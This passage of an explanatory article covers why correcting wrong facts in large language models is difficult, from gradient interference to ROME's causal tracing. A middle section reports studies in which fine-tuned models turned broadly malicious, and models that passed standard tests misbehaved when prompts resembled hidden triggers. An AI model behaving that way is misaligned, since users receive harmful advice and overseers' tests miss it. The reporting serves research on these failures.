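# Why a wrong answer in a 200-billion-parameter language model is hard to edit

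## How a language model stores and produces an answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a string of words, computes the probability of every possible next piece of text, picks one, and repeats until it has an answer. It computes these probabilities using a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during training. Knowledge editing is the attempt to change one of a trained model's answers, usually by changing some of these numbers, without changing anything else the model does.

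*Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) reported that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model released by the research collective EleutherAI in 2021, completes the sentence "Bell Labs is owned by" with "Google". The owner is Nokia. If a company directory contained the same mistake, a programmer could find the entry or line of code responsible, correct it, and be fairly confident that no other entry had changed. Eric Mitchell, then a doctoral student at Stanford, contrasted this with language models in *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. He said that developers of a language model do not know which of its billions of parameters need adjusting.

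### From the prompt to the next word

The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block. GPT-J, for example, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, vectors of 4,096 numbers, and 28 layers.

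Attention moves information from one position in the text to another. An attention block contains several heads. At each position, a head computes a "query" vector and compares it with the "key" vectors at that position and every earlier one. Positions whose keys match the query better get larger weights, and the weights sum to one. The head then uses these weights to average the positions' "value" vectors, and outputs the result. For example, at the position of "by", a head can draw mostly on what the model has computed at "Labs".

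The MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) works on each position separately. One matrix of weights turns the position's vector into a longer list of numbers, one for each neuron. A non-linear function then shrinks the negative numbers or sets them to zero. A second matrix turns the list back into a vector of the original length.

Neither block overwrites what it receives. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, write the state of a token after layer l as a sum:

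h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h is the running vector, a is the output of attention and m is the output of the MLP. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If "Google" scores one point higher than "Nokia", it is about 2.7 times as probable.

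Researchers have a rough account of where facts enter this process, though no step looks up a record. They write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Bell Labs, owned by, Nokia). *Attention Satisfies* (2023) illustrates the account with the prompt "LeBron James professionally plays". The MLP blocks add information about James, including basketball, at the tokens of his name, and attention then carries it to the last token, where the model predicts the next one. Much of the evidence for this account comes from models far smaller than those now in use.

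### What a parameter is and how training sets it

The parameters are the entries of all these matrices, and they start out random. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, the model predicts the next word of a text trillions of times during training, and after each attempt a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely.

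The nudge needs a measure of error, the loss. For a single prediction the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If "Nokia" gets a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30; at 0.5 it is 0.69. The gradient is a list with one slope per parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little and all others stayed put. A gradient step moves each parameter against its slope,

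new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope,

where the learning rate is a small number, such as 0.001, that sets the size of the step.

This is also why a weight has no label. Its final value is a random starting number plus a huge number of small corrections from text about corporate history, cookery, tax law and every other subject in the training data, and nothing records which text contributed what. Anyone with access to the model can read every value, but Quanta Magazine notes that the values do not explain how the model works, and that researchers can have strong evidence that a concept is in one part of a model and yet alter that concept by changing another part.

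The obvious way to correct an answer is fine-tuning, which means taking further gradient steps on a finished model with a chosen set of examples. Mitchell described two ways it goes wrong. If the adjustment is too small, the model names Rishi Sunak (then British prime minister) only in response to one exact wording, and if it is too large, the model also names him as prime minister of India. How far a step on one prompt shifts the answer to another depends on how much the two prompts' gradients overlap.

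Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model takes a great deal of memory, so many people use low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds on:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α is a scaling constant. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. BA is the same size as W, so training those 65,536 numbers can still change every entry of W. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) used LoRA to edit GPT-J, with r = 8, α = 32 and a learning rate of 0.001.

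### Three concepts on two neurons

Most concepts do not have their own neuron, so an editor can't expect to find one neuron for Bell Labs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that becomes active for the names of cities in one text, for the way a date is written in another and for pieces of computer code in a third. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, a particular pattern across several neurons, and letting the directions overlap. Researchers call such a direction a feature.

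*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand, in which two neurons represent three colours. The patterns for red (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2) are arrows spaced evenly around a circle. Multiplying each neuron's output by the matching number in red's pattern and adding the results measures how much red is present. Pure red gives 1. Pure green gives −1/2, and a rule that sets negative results to zero removes this interference.

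The scheme works as long as few colours are present at once. The two neurons produce the same outputs, (1/3, 0), for a dark red (one third red, no green, no blue) and a salmon (full red, two thirds each of green and blue), because the salmon's green and blue partly cancel its red.

Now suppose someone wants red to register more strongly and adds 0.2 to the output of the first neuron. Pure red now reads 1.2 instead of 1, but pure green and pure blue drop from 1 to 0.9. The first neuron takes part in all three colours, so there is no "red neuron" to adjust.

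In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks learn such arrangements by training very small ones to represent five features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were often present, but kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, cautioned that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. Later work has found signs of such arrangements in working language models. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite a study that decomposed the internal activity of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, into overlapping directions that people could interpret. One would expect facts about obscure companies to share neurons, because they rarely come up together.

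### Why the answer is wrong

Superposition makes weights hard to change in isolation. Depending on how the mistake came about, there may also be no good way to say which weights are wrong.

GPT-J's answer "Google" looks like a false association learned from data. Kang and Choi searched the Pile, the 800-gigabyte text collection used to train GPT-J, and found Bell Labs together with Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia in 1,744. In 38% of GPT-J's failures on their test, the model ranked a word higher than the right answer when that word also appeared more often with the subject. For facts whose subject and object hardly ever appeared together, the figure was 95%. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports a more recent case. Asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, a model answered the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American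 Academy of Arts and Sciences. On a measure of how much two terms overlap in text, "computer scientist" was about eight times as close to the wrong society as to the right one. For errors like these, an editor can look for the weights that make "Google" more likely after "Bell Labs". But it is hard to call those weights faulty, because they reflect a real regularity in the text and the model may need them for true statements that involve both companies.

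Other facts were never stored in the weights. A person's birthday can't be inferred from other facts, so a model can only memorise it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the statistics of training lead to errors on such facts even when the training text contains no mistakes. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the data, the paper predicts that a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. The wrong dates aren't stored in the weights either. The model outputs a date because a date fits the sentence, so correcting it means adding the missing fact rather than changing a stored one.

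Large models seem to have stored most of the facts they get wrong, at least for facts on Wikipedia. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it, and as known only if the model also answered four separate questions about it, two of them in reverse. A model might correctly answer where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) but not which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, leading models of late 2025, encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. When the models could reason before answering, that fell to 11–12%.

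Work on the internals of smaller models supports the same conclusion, with some qualifications. Yu and colleagues sorted wrong answers by whether the correct one ever ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in the output of some MLP block. If it did, they concluded that later attention heads had selected the wrong attribute. By that test, late selection accounted for 78% of errors in the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 33% in GPT-J. The top 1% of Llama-2's vocabulary is 320 tokens, which is a generous threshold, so the 78% figure probably overstates how often the model had the correct answer available.

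A model may answer wrongly even though its weights store the right fact, because it fails to retrieve it. How it retrieves the fact can also differ from one question to the next. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) looked for sets of neurons and attention heads that a model needs for one fact in one question format, such as multiple choice or fill-in-the-blank. In a representative test on countries' official languages, switching off such a set cut accuracy on that fact in that format by 29–89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. Elhelo and colleagues therefore warn that an edit aimed at one format may leave the old answer in place in the others.

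Finally, a model can have every relevant fact and still combine them badly. In one prompt from *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), the model must decide whether a physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. It may pick Einstein because the association between "special relativity" and "Einstein" is so strong that the "not" has little effect. Across 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists, error rates in one setting ranged from 2.5% to 37% depending on the model, and many errors remained where the model answered the underlying factual questions correctly on their own. The researchers attribute this to imbalances in training data and offer a theorem in support. The theorem assumes that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates, which is much of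 what the theorem is meant to explain, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the proof. With or without the theorem, the model has no false fact to edit in such cases, and weakening the link between Einstein and relativity would damage a true fact to fix one prompt.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the term "semantic illusion" for any wrong answer from a model that can, with its weights unchanged, answer an equivalent question correctly. Failures of recall and some slips in reasoning can fit that description. One cannot tell from the output alone which kind of error it is. To find out whether there is a stored mistake to remove, one has to ask the question in several ways, with and without room to reason.

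### How researchers score an edit

Editing research mostly sets the cause aside and treats every correction as the replacement of one object in a triple by another. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, use the example of a model that names Ilya Sutskever as Chief Scientist of OpenAI after Jakub Pachocki had taken over the post. Four measures are standard:

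| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How often the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit | "Who is the Chief Scientist of OpenAI?" now yields Pachocki |
| Generalization | How often it gives the new answer to rewordings | "Is Jakub Pachocki the Chief Scientist of OpenAI?" yields "Yes" |
| Locality | How often answers to unrelated prompts stay the same | "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" yields the same name as before |
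| Portability | How often the model draws the right consequences | The Chief Scientist's country of birth changes from Russia to Poland |

Some papers call reliability "efficacy" and locality "specificity". Portability is the newest of the four. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) introduced it after finding that earlier tests covered little more than paraphrases. Locality is a weaker test than its name suggests because it counts any unchanged answer as a success, even a wrong one, and covers only the prompts included in the test.

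An edit's measured success depends on the scoring method too. On a widely used benchmark called CounterFact, an edit traditionally succeeds if the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if it would have written neither. Pohl and colleagues applied MEMIT, a method that writes many facts into the MLP blocks at once, to GPT-J and scored the same benchmark in three ways. MEMIT scored 87% by the traditional comparison, the best of the four editing methods they tried. It scored 46% when they checked whether the new answer appeared in the model's generated text, and 31% on a stricter token-by-token test.

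### Why the tests insert false facts

CounterFact's edits are also deliberately false. A typical one replaces Paris with some other city as the capital of France. Before CounterFact, researchers relied on a question set called zsRE, but unedited models often already gave high scores to the answers that the edit was supposed to install. Huang and colleagues found that Llama2-7B, before any editing, answered 37% of zsRE questions correctly and scored 61% on WikiBio, another common set. A high score after editing is therefore little evidence of what the edit achieved. A model has almost certainly not learned that the capital of France is, say, Lyon, so if it gives that answer after editing, the edit is responsible.

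The habit continues in recent work such as *FisherEdit*, an editing method published in October 2026 that uses 975 CounterFact edits among its main tests. One exception is WikiBigEdit, a benchmark of more than 500,000 question–answer pairs drawn from real changes in the Wikidata database. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) uses it alongside CounterFact.

Tests with false targets give a clean measurement, but of a somewhat different task from correcting errors. The model has seen the capital of France countless times and recalls it easily, so the edit has to override that knowledge. This isn't the case for Bell Labs, a stranger's birthday or the band at the Boardwalk. A method could be good at overwriting strong, correct knowledge and still do poorly on errors where the knowledge is missing, or where it is present but the model fails to recall it.

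## One gradient step on one wrong answer

The smallest possible correction by training is one gradient step on one prompt. In a model with only three weights, we can work out by hand everything the step changes.

### A model with three weights

Suppose a model represents each prompt as three numbers, x, and computes a score from them with three weights, w:

score = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

A positive score picks answer 1 and a negative score picks answer 2. Training has left the weights at (−1, 0, 0.5).

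Prompt A is (1, 1, 0). The right answer is 1, but the score is −1, so the model picks answer 2. To correct this, take a gradient step that raises A's score. The slope of the score for each weight is the number that the weight multiplies, so the gradient is A itself. A step of size 1 adds A to the weights:

(−1, 0, 0.5) + (1, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 0.5)

A now scores +1, and the model picks the right answer. (The logarithmic loss used for language models would multiply all three slopes by 0.73 here, which shortens the step but keeps its direction.)

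The step also affects other prompts. B is a rewording of A, while C and D are unrelated to it.

| Prompt | Numbers | Score should be | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the corrected prompt | (1, 1, 0) | positive | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| B, a rewording | (1, 0, −1) | positive | −1.5 | −0.5 | +1 |
| C, unrelated | (0, 1, −1) | negative | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D, unrelated | (0, 0, 1) | positive | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

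B moves in the right direction but not far enough, so the model still gives the wrong answer to B's wording of the question. C moves by the same amount, which turns its right answer into a wrong one. D stays the same because it depends only on the third weight, which the step didn't change.

A second step on A would bring the weights to (1, 2, 0.5). That would correct B, with a score of +0.5, but push C further wrong, to +1.5. Mitchell's example of the British prime minister has the same pattern.

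A better correction is to change only the first weight, from −1 to 1, which gives the right answer to all four prompts. In that sense, the first weight was the faulty one. But identifying it requires knowing about prompts B and C as well as A. The slopes for the first and second weights are equal on A, so a gradient step on A changes both by the same amount.

### The gradient-overlap rule

The same calculation works, approximately, for any model whose scores vary smoothly with its parameters. Write g_A for the gradient of A's score and η for the step size. The step changes each parameter by η times its slope for A. The effect on B is that change times the parameter's slope for B, added up over all parameters:

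change in B's score ≈ η (g_A · g_B)

The dot product g_A · g_B is large when the scores for both prompts depend on the same parameters in the same direction. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) derives the rule from a Taylor expansion by dropping the remainder after the first term, which grows with the square of the step. In the toy model, the score is a linear function of the weights, so the remainder is zero and the rule is exact. A·B and A·C are both 1, and the scores for B and C both rise by 1.

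B and C therefore have the same overlap with A. One change is a wanted generalization and the other is damage only because the right answers differ. In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) state the rule in terms of losses, which take the right answers into account. Learning one example improves the other if their loss gradients have a positive dot product, which they call transfer, and worsens it if the dot product is negative, which they call interference. Both depend on shared weights. If no two prompts overlapped, there would be no interference, but a correction would also apply only to one exact wording.

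The overlap is also symmetric. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) notes that training on one example affects a second as much as training on the second affects the first, as long as the approximation holds. Repairs can therefore undo each other. Suppose someone notices the damage to C and takes a step of size 1 to lower its score. The weights become (0, 0, 1.5). C is right again, but A falls from +1 to 0, where the model has no preference, and B returns to its starting score of −1.5.

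### Why nobody can check every prompt

Using the rule to test a correction in advance would require computing its overlap with every prompt whose answer should stay the same, and there are far too many prompts for that. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, and a single gradient of a 200-billion-parameter model takes up 800 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

A language model also has a score for every token in its vocabulary, not just one. For the first token of an answer, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the effect of training on prompt x on the answer to another prompt x′ as a product of three factors (the letters here are slightly different):

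change in log-probabilities for x′ ≈ −η · S(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x)

G is the error on x, which is the probability the model gave each token minus the probability it should have given. K contains the gradient overlaps between the two prompts, one for every pair of tokens. S converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities, which is necessary because making one token more likely makes the others less likely. For GPT-J, K has about 2.5 billion entries for each pair of prompts.

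For a few thousand prompts, it is simpler to run the corrected model on all of them and see which answers changed, as in locality tests.

But the damaged prompts can be hard to guess. Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, corrected FLAN-T5, a Google model, on a multiple-choice question about types of evaluation research. Afterwards it wrongly answered an unrelated question about whether "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" are duplicates. The correction had lowered the scores of the words "duplicates" and "not" on the evaluation question by 3.78 and 3.38, which made no difference because neither word was a plausible answer. About a tenth of that change carried over to the weight-loss question, where it turned a 0.07-point lead for "duplicates" over "not" into a 0.07-point deficit.

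Such losses were rare when Jin and Ren corrected one error at a time in FLAN-T5, whose score on earlier tasks fell by less than 0.15%. In BART0, another small model, the score fell by 8%. When they made corrections one after another, FLAN-T5's score fell by 3–5%, and later corrections undid some earlier ones. More than 95% of corrections worked immediately, but only 67–83% still worked at the end of the sequence. Mixing in old examples reduced the damage to earlier tasks. In the three-billion-parameter FLAN-T5, random old examples cut the loss from 4.4% to 1.9%, and examples that a separate model had forecast to be at risk cut it to 0.1%.

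### Where the approximation fails

The rule describes a single small step. Jin and Ren took 30 steps for each correction when they trained more than the last layer, and the gradients change slightly after each step. A neuron that outputs zero for some prompt has zero slope there, so the rule predicts that changing its incoming weights will do nothing. That prediction is wrong if the change is large enough to switch the neuron on. Many people also train with Adam, which rescales each parameter's slope before the step, so the model doesn't move exactly along the gradient.

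*Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports earlier work showing that fine-tuning on prompts can follow the linear approximation, but only under specific conditions on the prompts and the scale of training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found the overlaps fairly stable throughout training in a network for handwritten digits, which is a much easier setting.

The clearest negative result comes from *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, a second paper by Jin and Ren (2024). They fine-tuned all the weights of OLMo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model, on one new task at a time and measured how much worse it became at predicting documents from its original training data. The dot product of gradients had a correlation of only 0.061 with this damage, and the similarity of the texts predicted it no better.

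The damage still followed a pattern. For OLMo-1B and the seven-billion-parameter version, three numbers for each task and three for each document accounted for more than 69% of the variation across 85 tasks and about 140,000 documents. Jin and Ren could therefore predict the damage from a new task by measuring it on 30 examples and comparing the result with earlier fine-tuning runs, although they had to train the model for at least a few steps first. The overlap rule explains why a correction spreads, but it doesn't predict well what a full fine-tuning run will damage.

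One reason may be that a single total for the whole model can miss conflict in some parts, because agreement in other parts cancels it out. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) examined models trained on several subjects by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. The gradients for mathematics and for question answering had a cosine similarity close to zero throughout, yet performance in mathematics later fell.

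### Gradient similarity and the consequences of an edit

The rule does better at predicting which consequences of an edit a model will pick up. Qin, Zhang and colleagues studied edits such as changing Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024). After this edit, a model should also say that he speaks Arabic. Editing methods usually install the new fact more than 90% of the time, but the researchers note that success on related facts rarely exceeds 50%.

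For each pair of facts, they computed the cosine similarity of the gradients, which is the dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from −1 to 1, and for A and B in the toy model it is 0.5. They then edited GPT-2 XL and the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 and compared the similarity with how far the related answer had shifted. The highest correlation was 0.85. Some of that correlation may reflect whether the edit worked, since the results fell into two clusters that the researchers attribute to successful and failed edits.

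Both edited models failed on negation, completing "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the original and negated sentences were very similar, so raising the probability of "Syria" in one raised it in the other. The paper's abstract attributes this failure to very low similarity, but the paper's measurements show high similarity. When asked which language DiCaprio speaks, an edited model might also answer "Syria". The gradient for that wrong answer was closer to the edit's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was.

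Edits failed across languages for the opposite reason. In Baichuan, a model for Chinese and English, the gradients for the same fact in the two languages had a similarity near zero. Edits made in one language mostly didn't carry over to the other, so a user could get the corrected answer in English and the old one in Chinese.

These results are correlations from editing methods that rewrite selected layers rather than take a plain gradient step on all the weights. Qin and colleagues also found no significant correlation for facts that should have stayed the same. So their measure helps predict the intended spread of an edit, but they have not shown that it predicts unwanted changes to other facts.

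### How one strange text spreads

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the damage directly in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025). They had a language model write 1,320 short texts, each containing one of twelve keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. The texts ranged from plain facts to fantastical stories and scrambled words. One text included the claim that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion.

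They trained a model on each text separately, putting the text in one of the eight places in each batch of ordinary training data for 20 to 40 batches in a row. Then they gave the model openings that were unrelated to the text but shared its theme, such as "The color of polluted water is", and compared the probability of the keyword before and after training. They call the average ratio the priming score. After training on the text about joy, the model described polluted water as often a muddy brown but sometimes vermilion, and it also called sand and human skin vermilion.

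The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword in its original text before training. Priming occurred when that probability was below about one in a thousand, with very little above that threshold. This held for Google's PaLM-2 and Gemma and for Meta's Llama. Three exposures to a text were enough to produce the pattern, even when they were 20 batches apart. Priming was much weaker across themes, for instance when a model trained on a text about a colour was then asked about countries.

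A surprising word causes more priming, but the researchers say they still don't know the mechanism. One possible explanation is that learning a surprising word takes a larger change. Raising a probability from one in 100,000 to near certainty adds 11.5 to its natural logarithm, compared with 2.3 when starting from one in ten. Learning and priming did increase together over the first five steps in PaLM-2, but not in Gemma or Llama.

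If the threshold applies to factual corrections, their side effects should depend on how much probability the model already gives the right answer. Training GPT-J to say that Nokia owns Bell Labs may cause little priming if "Nokia" was already a close second to "Google". The deliberately false facts in editing benchmarks are more likely to fall below the threshold, so these benchmarks may exaggerate priming.

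Sun and colleagues found two remedies. The first is to rewrite the text so that the keyword is less surprising. For a text that called ripe bananas vermilion, the rewrite mentioned "a bright red-orange color" before naming it. On the 48 texts that caused the most priming, rewriting cut the score by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text.

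The researchers discovered the other remedy by accident. They discarded the largest 8% of the parameter changes. In PaLM-2, this reduced priming by a median of 96%, while the model retained most of what it had learned from the text and predicted Wikipedia articles as well as before. Results were similar in Gemma and Llama. PaLM-2 also retained the text when the researchers kept only the largest 15% of the changes, so the size of a change is a poor guide to which parameters are responsible for an answer.

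### From insecure code to robbing banks

Vermilion sand is still about colours, but the most distant known side effect came from training on computer code. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers in conversations unrelated to programming, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

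Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect with ordinary wrong answers in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. They trained separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, then tested them on 44 unrelated prompts. Wrong answers in any field made the model broadly misaligned, and subtly wrong answers made it slightly more misaligned than obviously wrong ones. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

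Copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned, and factual corrections normally consist of correct answers. The amount of wrong data matters too. In mixed datasets, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad. These experiments don't show that teaching a model who owns Bell Labs could make it malicious. They do show that side effects can appear far outside the subject of the training, in areas a locality test wouldn't cover. A test of corrected car advice would probably include questions about other cars, not about ways to make money.

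The reported rates vary widely. Wang and colleagues cite a 14-billion-parameter model that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while a 32-billion-parameter model in a later study did so 4.5% of the time. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that these rates depend on the judge, the threshold and the prompts, so figures from different studies are hard to compare.

### Personas or proximity

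To explain the effect, Wang and colleagues used a tool that splits a model's internal activity into 2.1 million features, and compared GPT-4o's features before and after the training. One feature that had become more active, which they called the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers.

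They suggest that GPT-4o learned many kinds of character from its original training text, including ones who give terrible advice. Strengthening such a character makes its other behaviour more likely, as well as the bad car advice that the training rewards. The second weight in the toy model has a similar role because A and C both use it, so correcting A also affects C. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four models with public weights. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rates back almost to normal.

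Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea of a general evil persona. They measured how close 822 test prompts were to the training data in each model's internal activity before fine-tuning. Answers to closer prompts tended to become more harmful after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead told the original models to act evil, the pattern disappeared on average. The −0.73 figure somewhat overstates the relationship because it uses averages over groups of prompts and the best-performing layer of each model. Still, the result fits the general idea behind the overlap rule, that training most changes the answers to prompts similar to the training data.

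Their strongest evidence against a single persona comes from a model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the internal direction associated with its own misalignment cut the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. Shared features probably carry the effect from one subject to another, as experiments by OpenAI and by Vetter and colleagues suggest. But these features seem to differ with the training data, so a repair that works on one model can make another worse.

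### Whether the damage goes away

Wang and colleagues found the misalignment easy to reverse. They took the copy of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which reduced the misalignment rate to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviour had not fully returned to its original level after 180 steps.

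Later work gives reasons to doubt that misalignment can be reversed so quickly. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to reverse the misalignment, and the model then resisted further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. They tested financial advice, so their finding doesn't directly overturn OpenAI's result with code.

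In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a more serious problem in models they trained on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the insecure-code training data, for example by asking for the answer as a Python string.

Mixing good and bad examples from the start had a similar result. When 20% to 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate was 22–25% when the instructions asked for a Python string. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored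 on a fishing trip were misaligned.

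## Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome: finding a fact and rewriting it

A gradient step changes every weight that contributes to an error in the output. Researchers can instead find where the model recalls the fact and rewrite only the weights there, an approach called locate-then-edit. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made the strongest case for this approach in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, with a method they named ROME (Rank-One Model Editing).

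ROME's best-known edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. On the paper's project page, Meng and colleagues report that the edited model responds to a prompt about travelling from Berlin to the tower as if the tower were in Rome. When prompted about nearby sights, it suggests places in Rome. Neither prompt repeats the sentence used to make the edit, and the researchers take this as evidence that the edit changed the model's knowledge rather than just training it to repeat a sentence.

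### Three runs of the same prompt

ROME uses causal tracing to find its target. Causal tracing compares three runs of a model on the same prompt. For example, GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers record the vector at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
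3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but overwrite one vector, at one token and one layer, with its value from the clean run. The later layers compute their answer from this mixture.

The third run is repeated work: the researchers do it for every combination of token and layer. For each one they calculate how much of the right answer comes back:

indirect effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one vector restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

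Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. Adding noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the loss.

The top layers at the last token of the prompt also had a large effect, as expected, because the model reads its answer from there. The discovery was the earlier site, at the last token of "Space Needle". At that point the model has not yet reached the words "is in downtown", so it has no information that the question will be about a location. It seems to retrieve a range of facts about the subject in case they are needed later.

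To find which blocks recall the fact, the researchers restored the outputs of MLP blocks and attention blocks separately. At the last subject token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6. Restoring the output of any single block made almost no difference, so they had to restore about ten layers at a time. Even in the original experiments, then, tracing identified a band of layers rather than a single layer.

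A further test restored a vector while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring one in higher layers worked almost as well as before. The clean vector from a low layer evidently has to pass through the middle MLP blocks to help.

Some facts didn't fit the pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player", and the model's recall that Mitsubishi Electric is headquartered in Tokyo did not depend on the word "Electric".

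### An MLP matrix as a memory

Meng and colleagues proposed the account of recall in the LeBron James example based on these traces. In that account, the middle MLP blocks supply what the model has learned about the subject. They also conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact equally well.

The editing method treats the second matrix of an MLP block as a memory. The first matrix and the non-linear function turn the vector at "Tower" into a pattern of neuron activity, which serves as the key, k. The second matrix, W, turns the key into a value, v = Wk, and the block adds this value to the running vector. (These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention.) One matrix can hold many such pairs. If the columns of a matrix K are the keys and the columns of V are the values, W should make WK as close as possible to V.

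Editing then becomes a problem with an exact solution. ROME looks for the new matrix Ŵ that keeps ŴK as close as possible to V, on the condition that the edited subject's key yields the new value. The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The symbols mean the following:

- k\* is the key for the subject, here the Eiffel Tower.
- v\* is the new value, one that makes the model answer "Rome".
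- v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the new value and what the layer outputs now.
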